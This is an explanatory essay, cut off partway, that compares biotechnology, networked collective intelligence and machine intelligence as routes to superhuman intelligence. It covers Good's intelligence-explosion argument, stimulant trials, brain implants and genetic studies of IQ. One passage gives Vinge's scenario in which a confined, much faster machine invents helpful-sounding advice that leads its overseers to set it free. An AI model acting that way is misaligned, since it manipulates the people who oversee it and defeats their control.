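# Biotechnology, the Internet and machine intelligence compared as routes to superhuman intelligence

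## What are the three routes, and what would count as reaching superhuman intelligence?

Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is the ability to outperform the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Writers on the future of intelligence have proposed three main ways to reach it. The biotechnology route would raise people's intelligence through drugs, implants, genetic selection or genetic editing. The Internet route would join people, networks, computers and databases into a system with superhuman abilities. The machine route would create superhuman intelligence in computers by programming it, training it or copying it from the brain.

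People have used schooling, writing and tools to improve their thinking for millennia, and few expected this to cause a sudden break in history. The three routes drew a different kind of attention because of a 1960s argument that a mind able to design better minds would start a chain of further improvements. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that most of the discussion that followed took place outside universities, in popular books, Internet forums and workshops.

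### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959, according to the timeline that Muehlhauser drew up in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good left some of the steps implicit and Chalmers filled them in. Together they run:

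1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning holds for the machine it designs, and for the one after that. If each machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

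Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess at the principles behind its successors, because ultraintelligent machines would devise them.

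The five steps imply that each machine is more intelligent than the last, but that isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of intelligence on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as the argument requires, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 units. An explosion also requires an assumption about how large each gain is compared with the last.

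Chalmers restated the argument as a set of premises so that critics can see which one to deny. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. Each assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest in building the next system. Chalmers allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", far more time than most enthusiasts did. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but the earlier steps need separate evidence.

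Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Chalmers said that physical limits rule out infinite speed, though he doubted that human brains come anywhere near those limits. Neither explosion guarantees the other, since machines could get faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

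The argument still has serious defenders, including Chalmers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Thorstad, a nontrivial minority of AI researchers also accept it. Good applied it to machines, but the reasoning would work for any mind that can improve the means of making better minds. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce made the same kind of claim about biology. Pearce called people organic robots and argued that they will rewrite their own source code and reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving themselves.

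### How the list of routes grew

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, had already extended the idea beyond machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) named four ways science might create superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. He called the resulting change the technological singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working.

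Vinge took the number of means as an extra reason for confidence, presumably because one may succeed where another fails. That reason is weaker than it looks because, by Vinge's own account, three of the four means (computers, networks and interfaces) depend in large part on better computer hardware. A long stall in hardware would have held back all three at once, leaving only the biological means as a real backup.

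Vinge's 1993 paper grouped interfaces and networks together as intelligence amplification, which in its narrower sense means making a person more capable through close work with computers. His examples included mixed teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, and local networks that would make a committee more effective than its members.

By June 2008 the list had five entries. That month the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report, *The Singularity* (2008), with pieces by Zorpette, Horgan and others. It ended with Vinge's *Signs of the singularity* (2008), which distinguished an AI scenario, an intelligence amplification scenario, a biomedical scenario, an Internet scenario and one called Digital Gaia. Intelligence amplification now covered only interfaces, and networks with their users had a separate scenario. In Digital Gaia, the microprocessors embedded in everyday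 objects form a network effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

The idea of Digital Gaia predates its late addition to the list of routes. Vinge told the interviewer Marshall, in *Time Will Tell*, that the 1993 paper had mentioned the possibility in passing, and the slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* raised it under the heading of fine-grained distributed systems. Vinge's notes for a conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), list AI, intelligence amplification, networks plus humanity and Digital Gaia, but no longer include a separate biomedical path. A later passage in the notes may explain the omission, as Vinge wrote that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context.

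Bostrom (2009) sorted the possibilities more simply in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the Edge website's question "What will change everything?" He began with individual brains, which people can improve through education and nutrition, drugs for memory and concentration, or genetic selection and engineering. He then turned to collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a group rather than of its members. Peer review raises it, as do norms against personal attacks in argument, a larger working population and better tools for collaboration, for which he gave various Internet applications as recent examples. He wrote that individual and collective enhancement held great promise and deserved vigorous pursuit, but he set machines apart by discussing them last and introducing the word "superintelligence" only then.

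### Why three headings are enough

These lists overlap heavily, and most of their entries can be grouped by where the extra thinking happens: in a human brain, across people and computers working together, or in a machine.

| Where the extra thinking happens | Vinge's means, 1993 | Vinge's scenarios, 2008 | Bostrom's essay, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In human brains (biotechnology route) | Improving the natural intellect | Biomedical | Drugs, genetic selection, genetic engineering |
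| Across people and computers (Internet route) | Large networks and their users | Internet | Collective intelligence, including Internet applications |
| In machines (machine route) | "Awake" computers | AI; Digital Gaia | Artificial intelligence, including whole brain emulation |
| Depends on the case | Intimate interfaces | Intelligence amplification | External aids such as spreadsheets |

Digital Gaia counts as machine intelligence because its superhuman being consists of processors; people live among them but do none of the essential work. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer, also counts as machine intelligence. Its design comes from neuroscience, but the resulting mind runs on hardware that engineers can speed up and copy. This comparison leaves out schooling and nutrition, which are on Bostrom's list, because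 they are not biotechnology.

Interfaces are hard to assign to a single route. In the report that Zorpette and Horgan opened, Vinge observed that the biomedical scenario has much in common with intelligence amplification, with computers involved only indirectly. His example of a near-term amplifier was a head-up display that draws on Internet search, mathematical software and modeling tools to give its wearer a kind of synthetic intuition. An implant that improves the brain's own memory belongs with biotechnology. The display belongs with the Internet route, on a very small scale, because its wearer relies on databases and on what other people have put online.

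A harder example comes from the science-fiction writer David Brin, whom Vinge paraphrased in 2010. Brin imagined a computer serving as an extra layer of cortex, supplying as much processing power as needed, while the organic part supplies desires and goals. Almost all the growth in such a system would be in the computer. As the system improved, it would increasingly resemble a machine intelligence directed by a person, and the evidence for or against it would be mostly evidence about machines.

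Vinge told Marshall that the routes would all mix together, and that people could dispute how intimate a connection must be before it creates a new category of being. He still found it helpful to discuss them separately, especially since some might produce strong results before the others. In his view, the great virtue of interfaces, the Internet and biomedicine was that they give people a way to guide the transition.

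### Where the threshold lies

The superhuman threshold is the point at which some person, group or machine first has superhuman intelligence. The comparison is with the best humans, so a system that matches an average adult in every field (AI, in Chalmers's terms) has not reached it. Superhuman intelligence must also be broad. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a chess program beats everyone at chess, but neither is close to the threshold. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel.

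There is less agreement on how large the lead must be. Bostrom required an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains, and by 2009 one that "vastly outperforms" them. Chalmers's AI++ requires an even larger lead, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The threshold for superhuman intelligence is lower than any of these, roughly at Chalmers's AI+, because a system only has to outperform the best humans by a modest margin. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree on whether it is superintelligent, because one of them has Bostrom's margin in mind.

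Bostrom accepted that a superhuman intelligence could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things that no individual can, they are not intellects and in many fields do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion creates a difficulty for the Internet route, whose candidate is a group of this kind. Vinge acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2008, when he called the Internet scenario the most likely to leave room for argument over whether the singularity had happened.

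The definition does not require consciousness, although Vinge's talk of computers "waking up" suggests otherwise. Bostrom left the question open. Chalmers measured intelligence wholly by behavior, and argued that a system with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

A number would be a convenient way to mark the threshold, and the one most people know is IQ. Psychologists calculate it by giving a test to a large sample of people and setting the mean at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. A person's IQ is 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is how many standard deviations they scored above the mean (negative if below). If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of people score above 115, about 2 percent above 130, and roughly one in 740 above 145.

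An IQ score is a rank within a human population. On the bell curve, a score of about 195 corresponds to one person in 8 billion, which is roughly the world's population. A score of 250 would correspond to one person in more than 10²³, far more people than have ever lived, so no sample could make it meaningful. The scale also does not measure amounts of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70. The tests have a maximum score, too. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test, yet nobody thought such pairs had ended the human era. IQ remains useful for the biotechnology route as long as the gains stay within the human range. For networks and machines, there is little choice but to compare performance on actual work, field by field.

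### Faster minds, better minds and larger groups

A mind could surpass people in more than one way, and Vinge called one of them, thinking faster, "weak superhumanity". He described it while discussing whether a superhuman machine could be kept confined. He compared the machine to a person confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner could do a thousand years of thinking in less than nine hours of the masters' time. Vinge argued that within years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that happened to set them free.

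Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what it would be like, but he offered a comparison. A dog's mind sped up until it had lived a thousand years would presumably still have no human insights, unless someone had cleverly rewired it first.

Chalmers was stricter and did not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. This makes less difference to the superhuman threshold than one might expect, because people compare performance in ordinary time. A machine as able as the best scientists, and a million times faster, would get through a forty-year career in about twenty minutes, and it would be odd to deny that it outperforms them. A machine of average ability at the same speed is a harder case, because the example of the sped-up dog suggests that extra time may not make up for what a mind lacks.

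Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter summarized by the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, which corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, in the way that other animals cannot do much of human reasoning. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and can be improved by adding members or organizing them better. Bostrom calls the tasks each form is suited to its direct reach. He argues that all three have the same indirect reach, since any of them could eventually build the others.

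The collective form is limited because it works best on tasks that can be split into parts, and splitting them requires extra communication. In an example from the same notes, a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the Internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A group often has a wider range of knowledge and approaches than any one member, though a single fast system could in principle have that variety too.

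The routes differ in which forms of superintelligence they could produce. Changes to the brain could produce a better mind but hardly a much faster one, because neurons are slow. Digital components are ten million times as fast, according to the notes. People on a network can form only a collective superintelligence, if they can form one at all. Machines could achieve all three forms, because engineers can run a program faster, redesign it, or have copies of it work together.

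### Two thresholds

The superhuman threshold concerns what a system can do, but Good's argument depends on whether improvement continues, which requires a second threshold. The self-sustaining threshold is the point at which each gain in intelligence produces a further gain at least as large, so that improvement does not fade out. The system in the series above, with gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 units, stays below this threshold, but it would have reached it if every 10 units had produced 10 more.

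Either threshold can come first. A program that designs AI systems may be better at this than any human engineer while remaining mediocre at law, medicine and conversation. If each version produces a successor that is better at the same job by at least as much as before, the program has crossed the self-sustaining threshold without being superhuman in the general sense. In a passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, the AI writers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon begin their account of machines designing machines with an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. They do not require it to be better at everything.

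Suppose instead that the program outperforms the best humans in every field, including AI design, but good ideas for redesign are getting scarce and each round yields half the gain of the one before. The program has crossed the superhuman threshold, but its improvement will still level off. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the computing companies Palm and Numenta, expected something close to this. In the report that Zorpette and Horgan opened, he predicted machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quite soon, but denied that any runaway would follow. He argued that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and that intelligence depends on experience and training as well as on brain size and algorithms.

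Whether a route leads to either threshold depends on what its advocates have shown so far in actual people, groups or machines, and on how far it can go before it is limited by the biology of neurons, communication overhead or the supply of hardware. These factors differ greatly between brains, networks and computers. Whether the self-sustaining threshold could matter within a lifetime also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A drug trial lasts years, and children with selected genes need two decades to grow up. In the fastest scenario that Bostrom described in 2009, a machine that rewrites itself goes all the way to superintelligence in weeks or hours.

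## How much can drugs and brain implants raise an adult's intelligence?

An adult's brain has finished growing, so the biotechnology route can improve it only by changing its chemistry or adding hardware. Each approach had a widely cited result by the mid-2000s. In 1999 a team at Princeton produced mice with unusually good memories, and in 2006 a research group described a paralyzed man who could move a cursor on a screen by trying to move his hand. Meanwhile, many students and scientists had begun taking stimulants, hoping to think better.

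### Mice with better memories

Brains store memories partly by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. The NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving neuron, detects this simultaneous activity, and the current it lets through triggers the strengthening. In the forebrain, one part of the receptor comes in two versions, NR2A and NR2B. NR2B passes more current, but a rodent's brain makes less of it as the animal matures (Flinn, 2016, *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*). Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and their colleagues suspected that this decline is why adults remember less well than the young. Tsien told Leff (1999) that the team therefore asked whether extra NR2B would hold the receptor's channel open longer in an adult and keep its brain as flexible as a juvenile's.

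The researchers injected extra copies of the NR2B gene into mouse embryos, in a form that would raise production in the forebrain after birth. Until the tenth day of life, the current through the receptors was almost identical to that in ordinary mice. By day 18 it had fallen in the ordinary mice but stayed high in the altered ones, whose connections also strengthened more after stimulation. The altered animals became known as Doogie mice, after the teenage prodigy in the television series *Doogie Howser, M.D.*

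The team then tested memory in several ways. Mice sniff longer at an unfamiliar object than at one they remember. Both groups recognized a familiar object on the first day, but only the altered mice still recognized it up to three days later. In another test, the mice received a shock together with a tone. Both groups froze equally at the time, but the altered mice froze more when they returned to the cage or heard the tone again an hour, a day or ten days later. They also stopped freezing sooner once the cage or tone had come several times without a shock, so they were not simply more fearful. In a third test, they found a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water faster than the ordinary mice in the third and fourth sessions, and then the ordinary mice caught up.

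The altered mice therefore kept memories longer and learned faster, but in the pool they ended up no better than the others. The team presented the work as evidence that genetic changes can enhance intelligence as well as memory in mammals. The tests support the claim about memory much better than the claim about intelligence.

A second experiment by the same laboratory, in 2001, makes the gain look even smaller. For two weeks, half of the altered mice and half of the ordinary ones spent three hours a day in a large box with toys, tunnels, a wheel and hidden chews, which the researchers changed every two days. Ordinary mice from the box did as well on the fear tests as the altered mice, and they matched altered mice from plain cages at recognizing objects. Their NR2B levels had risen by 250 percent. Flinn points out that most laboratory animals get no such stimulation, so part of the extra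 gene's effect may have been to make up for a dull cage.

The two treatments did add up on the hardest test. According to *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function*, altered mice that had also used the box remembered objects for up to a week. Wang, Cui and colleagues later extended the finding to rats in *Genetic enhancement of memory and long-term potentiation but not CA1 long-term depression*. But the genetic change is made in embryos, so the most it offered adults was a target for a future drug.

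### The stimulants of 2008

The drugs people were actually taking had other targets. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), blocks the protein that clears the signaling chemical dopamine from the gaps between neurons and, more weakly, the one that clears norepinephrine, so both chemicals stay active longer. Dextroamphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil, sold as Provigil for narcolepsy, blocks dopamine clearance only weakly. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, list indirect effects on at least five other signaling chemicals, and nobody has established which of these matter for thinking.

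In January 2008 Nature polled its readers online about drugs taken to improve focus, concentration or memory, and 1,400 people from 60 countries responded. *Poll results* (Maher, 2008) reported that one in five had taken such a drug without a medical reason. Of those users, 62 percent had taken methylphenidate, 44 percent had taken modafinil, and roughly half had suffered unpleasant side effects. Four-fifths of all respondents thought healthy adults should be free to take the drugs, and a third said they would feel pressure to give them to their own children if other children at school were taking them. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures probably overstate use among scientists in general, though they are a better guide to attitudes at the time.

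That December, the law professor Henry Greely and several co-authors argued in the same journal that mentally competent adults should be presumed free to enhance themselves. Their commentary, *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (2008), put the drugs in the same category as education, sleep and information technology. They wrote that stimulants improve attention, working memory and self-control in most healthy people. But they also asked how large the effects were and whether students who took the drugs would know more at the end of a course, since most of the research had used simple laboratory tasks. The neuroscientist Anjan Chatterjee told Maher that the popular drugs seemed to have fairly mild effects, and called the media interest "neurogossip".

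### What the trials found

Later analyses support Chatterjee. To combine trials that used different tests, researchers divide the difference between the average scores on the drug and on placebo by the standard deviation of the scores. This gives the standardized mean difference, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of single doses in adults who were not short of sleep. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) covered 19 trials of modafinil, some of them with psychiatric patients.

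IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so multiplying a standardized difference by 15 shows what a gain of the same relative size would be in IQ points.

| Drug | Source | Trials | Overall effect (95% interval) | Same effect in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | Roberts and colleagues | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 1.8 |
| Modafinil | *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* | 19 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) | 1.5 |
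| Methylphenidate | Roberts and colleagues | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 3.2 |
| Dextroamphetamine | Roberts and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | 3.2, but possibly none |

A gain of 3.2 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. That estimate is generous, because hardly any of these trials measured IQ and the effects last only as long as the dose. The true averages may also be lower, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that did not report enough data, and many of those had found no effect.

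They concluded that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement and can probably be dropped from the search for enhancers. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The average effect was the same as for methylphenidate, but results varied so much between studies that the interval includes both zero and a fairly useful gain.

The drugs' average effects also varied by ability. Methylphenidate most improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), with a smaller effect on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (0.27). Modafinil reliably improved only updating, the replacement of old items in working memory with new ones (0.28). Neither drug measurably helped people switch between tasks.

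### Attention and general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists infer a general ability from this. A drug that raised that ability should improve reasoning along with memory and attention. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, gave 48 healthy men a broad set of tests, once on placebo and once on methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine, with 16 men for each drug. The men on methylphenidate recalled about 21 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14 on placebo, but their scores for logical reasoning, working memory and processing speed did not differ significantly from placebo. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure, while caffeine shortened reaction times in a test of sustained attention. Groups of 16 are too small to rule out modest effects on reasoning, but a large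 effect would probably have shown up.

Someone who is more alert makes fewer slips on work they already know how to do. But a hard problem also requires a good method, and stimulants may make people's methods worse. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested this in *Not so smart?* (2023) with the knapsack problem. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible sets, too many to check one by one in the four minutes allowed.

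Forty adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and placebo in varying order, one per session, without knowing which was which. The four sessions were at least a week apart, and in each one the participants tried eight versions of the problem twice. They found the best set about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the average value of the sets they submitted was slightly lower on the drugs.

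People on the drugs tried harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest versions of the knapsack problem as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they moved six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack per attempt; the increases on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. But on all three drugs, each move added less value. Their first full knapsack was also further from the best one, which suggests that they were searching more at random.

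The participants who gained most per move on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those who gained least tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle and single doses at the high end of medical practice, so the reversal may not hold for other work. Still, it fits a common pattern in which performance rises with dopamine activity up to an optimum and then falls, so people already near the optimum have little to gain. This pattern works against reaching superhuman intelligence, which would require a drug that helps the ablest people at least as much as everyone else.

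### Why evolution might have left little to gain

Some writers have argued on evolutionary grounds that large, easy gains should not exist. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last.

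If a small change in the amount of one receptor made people much more intelligent with no drawbacks, nearly everyone would have it by now. Mutations that alter such amounts are common, so over hundreds of thousands of years some people would have been born with the change, and they would have left more descendants. Since most people don't have it, the change probably has a drawback. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, Hills and Hertwig cite the Princeton mice and ask why evolution hasn't already made this kind of change to NMDA receptors. Min Zhuo, a member of the original team, and colleagues had found a possible drawback in 2001, when they reported that mice with extra NR2B reacted more strongly to lasting inflammatory pain.

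*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes another trade-off, this time from brain stimulation. In a 2013 experiment, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh passed a weak current through the scalps of people learning a new set of number symbols. The review reports that stimulating one area sped up learning but made the new knowledge less automatic, and that stimulating another area did the opposite. Trade-offs don't always appear, though. When a stimulant helped one ability, Repantis and colleagues looked for losses in others and found none.

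Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, accepted the force of the objection and turned it into a test. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved to be that way. They described three kinds of acceptable answer:

- Conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, a heavy burden when food was scarce and a light one now. Hunter-gatherers also needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, whereas an office worker needs to ignore distractions.
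- Evolution favors whatever leaves more descendants, which is often not what people want. Contraception is an obvious improvement for many people that natural selection would never have produced.
- Engineers have materials and methods that evolution lacked, and they can work backward from a goal.

In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) added that writing and formal mathematics are too recent for much selection to have acted on them. Fairly minor changes to the brain might therefore improve both, though perhaps they would weaken the sense of smell or the ability to detect movement.

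This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that enhancement is impossible, but it offers much less to adults than to the unborn. Bostrom and Sandberg's most promising examples are a longer period of brain growth in infancy and more growth in the womb, which the size of the birth canal no longer limits so strictly. The 2021 paper suggests changes to inherited genes for mathematics and literacy. Adults would mostly gain mental energy and better concentration, roughly what stimulants already provide in small amounts. Even here, Bostrom and Sandberg were cautious about modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy, and until we know what else it does, we can't say what a person loses by sleeping less.

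### Implants

An implant can avoid part of the evolutionary objection, since natural selection could not have wired a computer to a brain. The best-known early demonstration was BrainGate, which used a square of 96 electrodes, four millimeters across. Surgeons implanted it in Matthew Nagle, who had been paralyzed from the neck down in a stabbing, placing it in his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. In July 2006 Leigh Hochberg, John Donoghue and colleagues reported in *Nature* that neurons there still fired when he tried to move his hand, three years after the injury. A computer learned to translate the firing into cursor movements. Nagle could open simulated email and adjust a television while talking, and he could open and close an artificial hand.

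Theodore Berger, whose group at the University of Southern California was designing chips to imitate the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, suggested that implants might one day let people upload expertise instantly. In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report, the science writer John Horgan explained why this was a long way off. Electrodes were the only precise way to record from neurons or influence them, and inserting them meant drilling through the skull, which risked infection and brain damage. A more basic problem was that nobody had any idea how the brain encodes memories, according to the neural-prosthesis researcher Andrew Schwartz. Without that knowledge, even much better electrodes couldn't be used to upload a skill.

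Brain implants are also limited by their small number of electrodes. Horgan put the brain's neurons at about 100 billion, so BrainGate has about one electrode for every billion neurons. The implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, first placed in a person in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 100 million neurons. In that first recipient, most of the threads carrying the electrodes slipped out of place within weeks, although the company recovered the lost performance by changing its software.

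Progress since 2006 has nevertheless been impressive, above all in speech. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had left almost impossible to understand. With 256 electrodes in his brain, a computer turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97.5 percent of the words correct. In June 2025 members of the same group reported turning his brain signals directly into a synthetic voice, almost without delay. He could stress a word or sing a short melody, and listeners understood a little under 60 percent of the words. That August, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralyzed people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy.

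These gains are enormous for people who cannot speak, but the implants have not yet reached the normal level. Most adults talk at about 150 words a minute, and others understand nearly all of it. The risks of brain surgery are also harder to justify for enhancing a healthy person than for restoring a lost function. Greely and his co-authors observed that a treatment with serious side effects might be acceptable for someone with severe dementia but not for a healthy person seeking an advantage.

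Even if surgery became safe and electrodes plentiful, it isn't clear how much a faster channel to a computer would add to a healthy person's thinking. In his 2014 book, Bostrom pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that the visual cortex is highly adapted to making sense of them. People can read only as fast as they can understand the text, and a faster channel would not help them understand it sooner. To raise intelligence, an implant would have to improve the processing inside the brain.

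The closest anyone had come to that by the end of the 2010s was an extension of Berger's work. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues reported on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the firing patterns that went with successful remembering in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns during new memory tests. Patients scored roughly 35 percent better with stimulation than without it. Epilepsy often damages memory, so much of that gain may have been repair. The tests also involved remembering pictures for minutes rather than solving problems.

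## How much can genetic selection and editing raise intelligence?

Embryo selection and editing act before the brain has developed, so in principle they could raise intelligence far more than a drug given to an adult. The size of the gain depends on how much genes account for differences in intelligence and whether anyone can find the genes involved. In the 2000s, researchers had good evidence about how much genes matter but were mostly wrong about whether the relevant ones could be found.

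### What heritability means

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance (the square of the standard deviation) in a population that comes from genetic differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have essentially the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If IQ scores correlate at 0.85 in identical twins and 0.60 in fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.5, assuming that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings. According to *Results of a “GWAS Plus”*, estimates for general cognitive ability typically range from 0.50 to 0.70 and sometimes reach 0.80.

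In 2025 the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics put up banners in New York's subway reading "IQ is 50% genetic", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). A heritability of 50 percent means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in IQ within one population at one time, not that half of any one person's IQ comes from their genes. If every child went to an equally good school, heritability would rise without any change in genes, because fewer environmental differences would remain.

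The environment can also affect intelligence when heritability is high. Test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, according to *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, which is much too fast for genetic change. Heritability within groups also doesn't explain a gap between them. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in a rich field and a poor one, genes may account for most of the differences in height within each field, while soil accounts for the whole difference in average height between the fields.

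Heritability limits how well anyone can predict intelligence from existing genetic differences, but not what a new genetic change could do. The mouse gene in the Princeton experiment, for example, had its effect because researchers added copies that ordinary mice don't carry.

### The search for intelligence genes

Most studies of the 2000s tested candidate genes. Researchers picked a gene with a known role in the brain, found a spot where people's DNA differs by a single letter, and checked whether people with different letters had different test scores. The samples were often tiny. A table of earlier findings in *The ATXN1 and TRIM31 genes are related to intelligence* lists one gene, IGF2R, reported from a sample of 102 people, and others from samples of 339 and 594.

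Suppose a genetic variant explains 0.1 percent of the variance in intelligence. In a sample of 102 people, it would have to appear to explain nearly 4 percent to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so any positive result would exaggerate its effect at least almost fortyfold. Detecting the variant reliably would take a sample of about 8,000. Because researchers could test many genes and journals preferred positive results, false findings accumulated.

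*Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives* (Chabris, Hebert and colleagues, 2011) retested 12 genetic variants with published links to intelligence, using data from 5,571 people from Wisconsin, 1,759 from the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts and 2,441 Swedish twins. Two of the variants were missing from both smaller datasets, which left 32 tests.

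If every variant had explained 0.1 percent of the variance, Chabris and colleagues would have expected 10 to 15 significant tests, compared with 1.6 by chance alone. They found one, for a variant in the gene SSADH among the Framingham participants, and the same variant's estimated effect was in the opposite direction in the Swedish twins. The Wisconsin sample did confirm well-established links between genes and other traits, such as the one between APOE and Alzheimer's disease, so faulty data don't explain the result. Combining all three datasets ruled out effects larger than 1.3 IQ points for any of the variants.

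Of the candidate genes linked to intelligence, only APOE has held up, and only partly. People with the e4 version have slightly lower cognitive function in old age, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* puts its share of the variance at about 1 percent. The effect probably comes from how brains age, which makes APOE a poor lead for raising intelligence in the young.

In the same paper, Chabris and colleagues compared the overall genetic similarity of unrelated people with the similarity of their scores, and confirmed earlier estimates that common variants account for about half of the variance. This genetic influence had to be spread over a great many variants, each too weak for a candidate-gene study to detect.

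### How genome-wide studies replaced the search

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of variants at once, without guessing in advance which ones matter. Testing a million variants at the usual 5 percent level would produce 50,000 false positives, so researchers require a result that chance would produce only once in 20 million tests. Detecting weak effects at that threshold takes very large samples.

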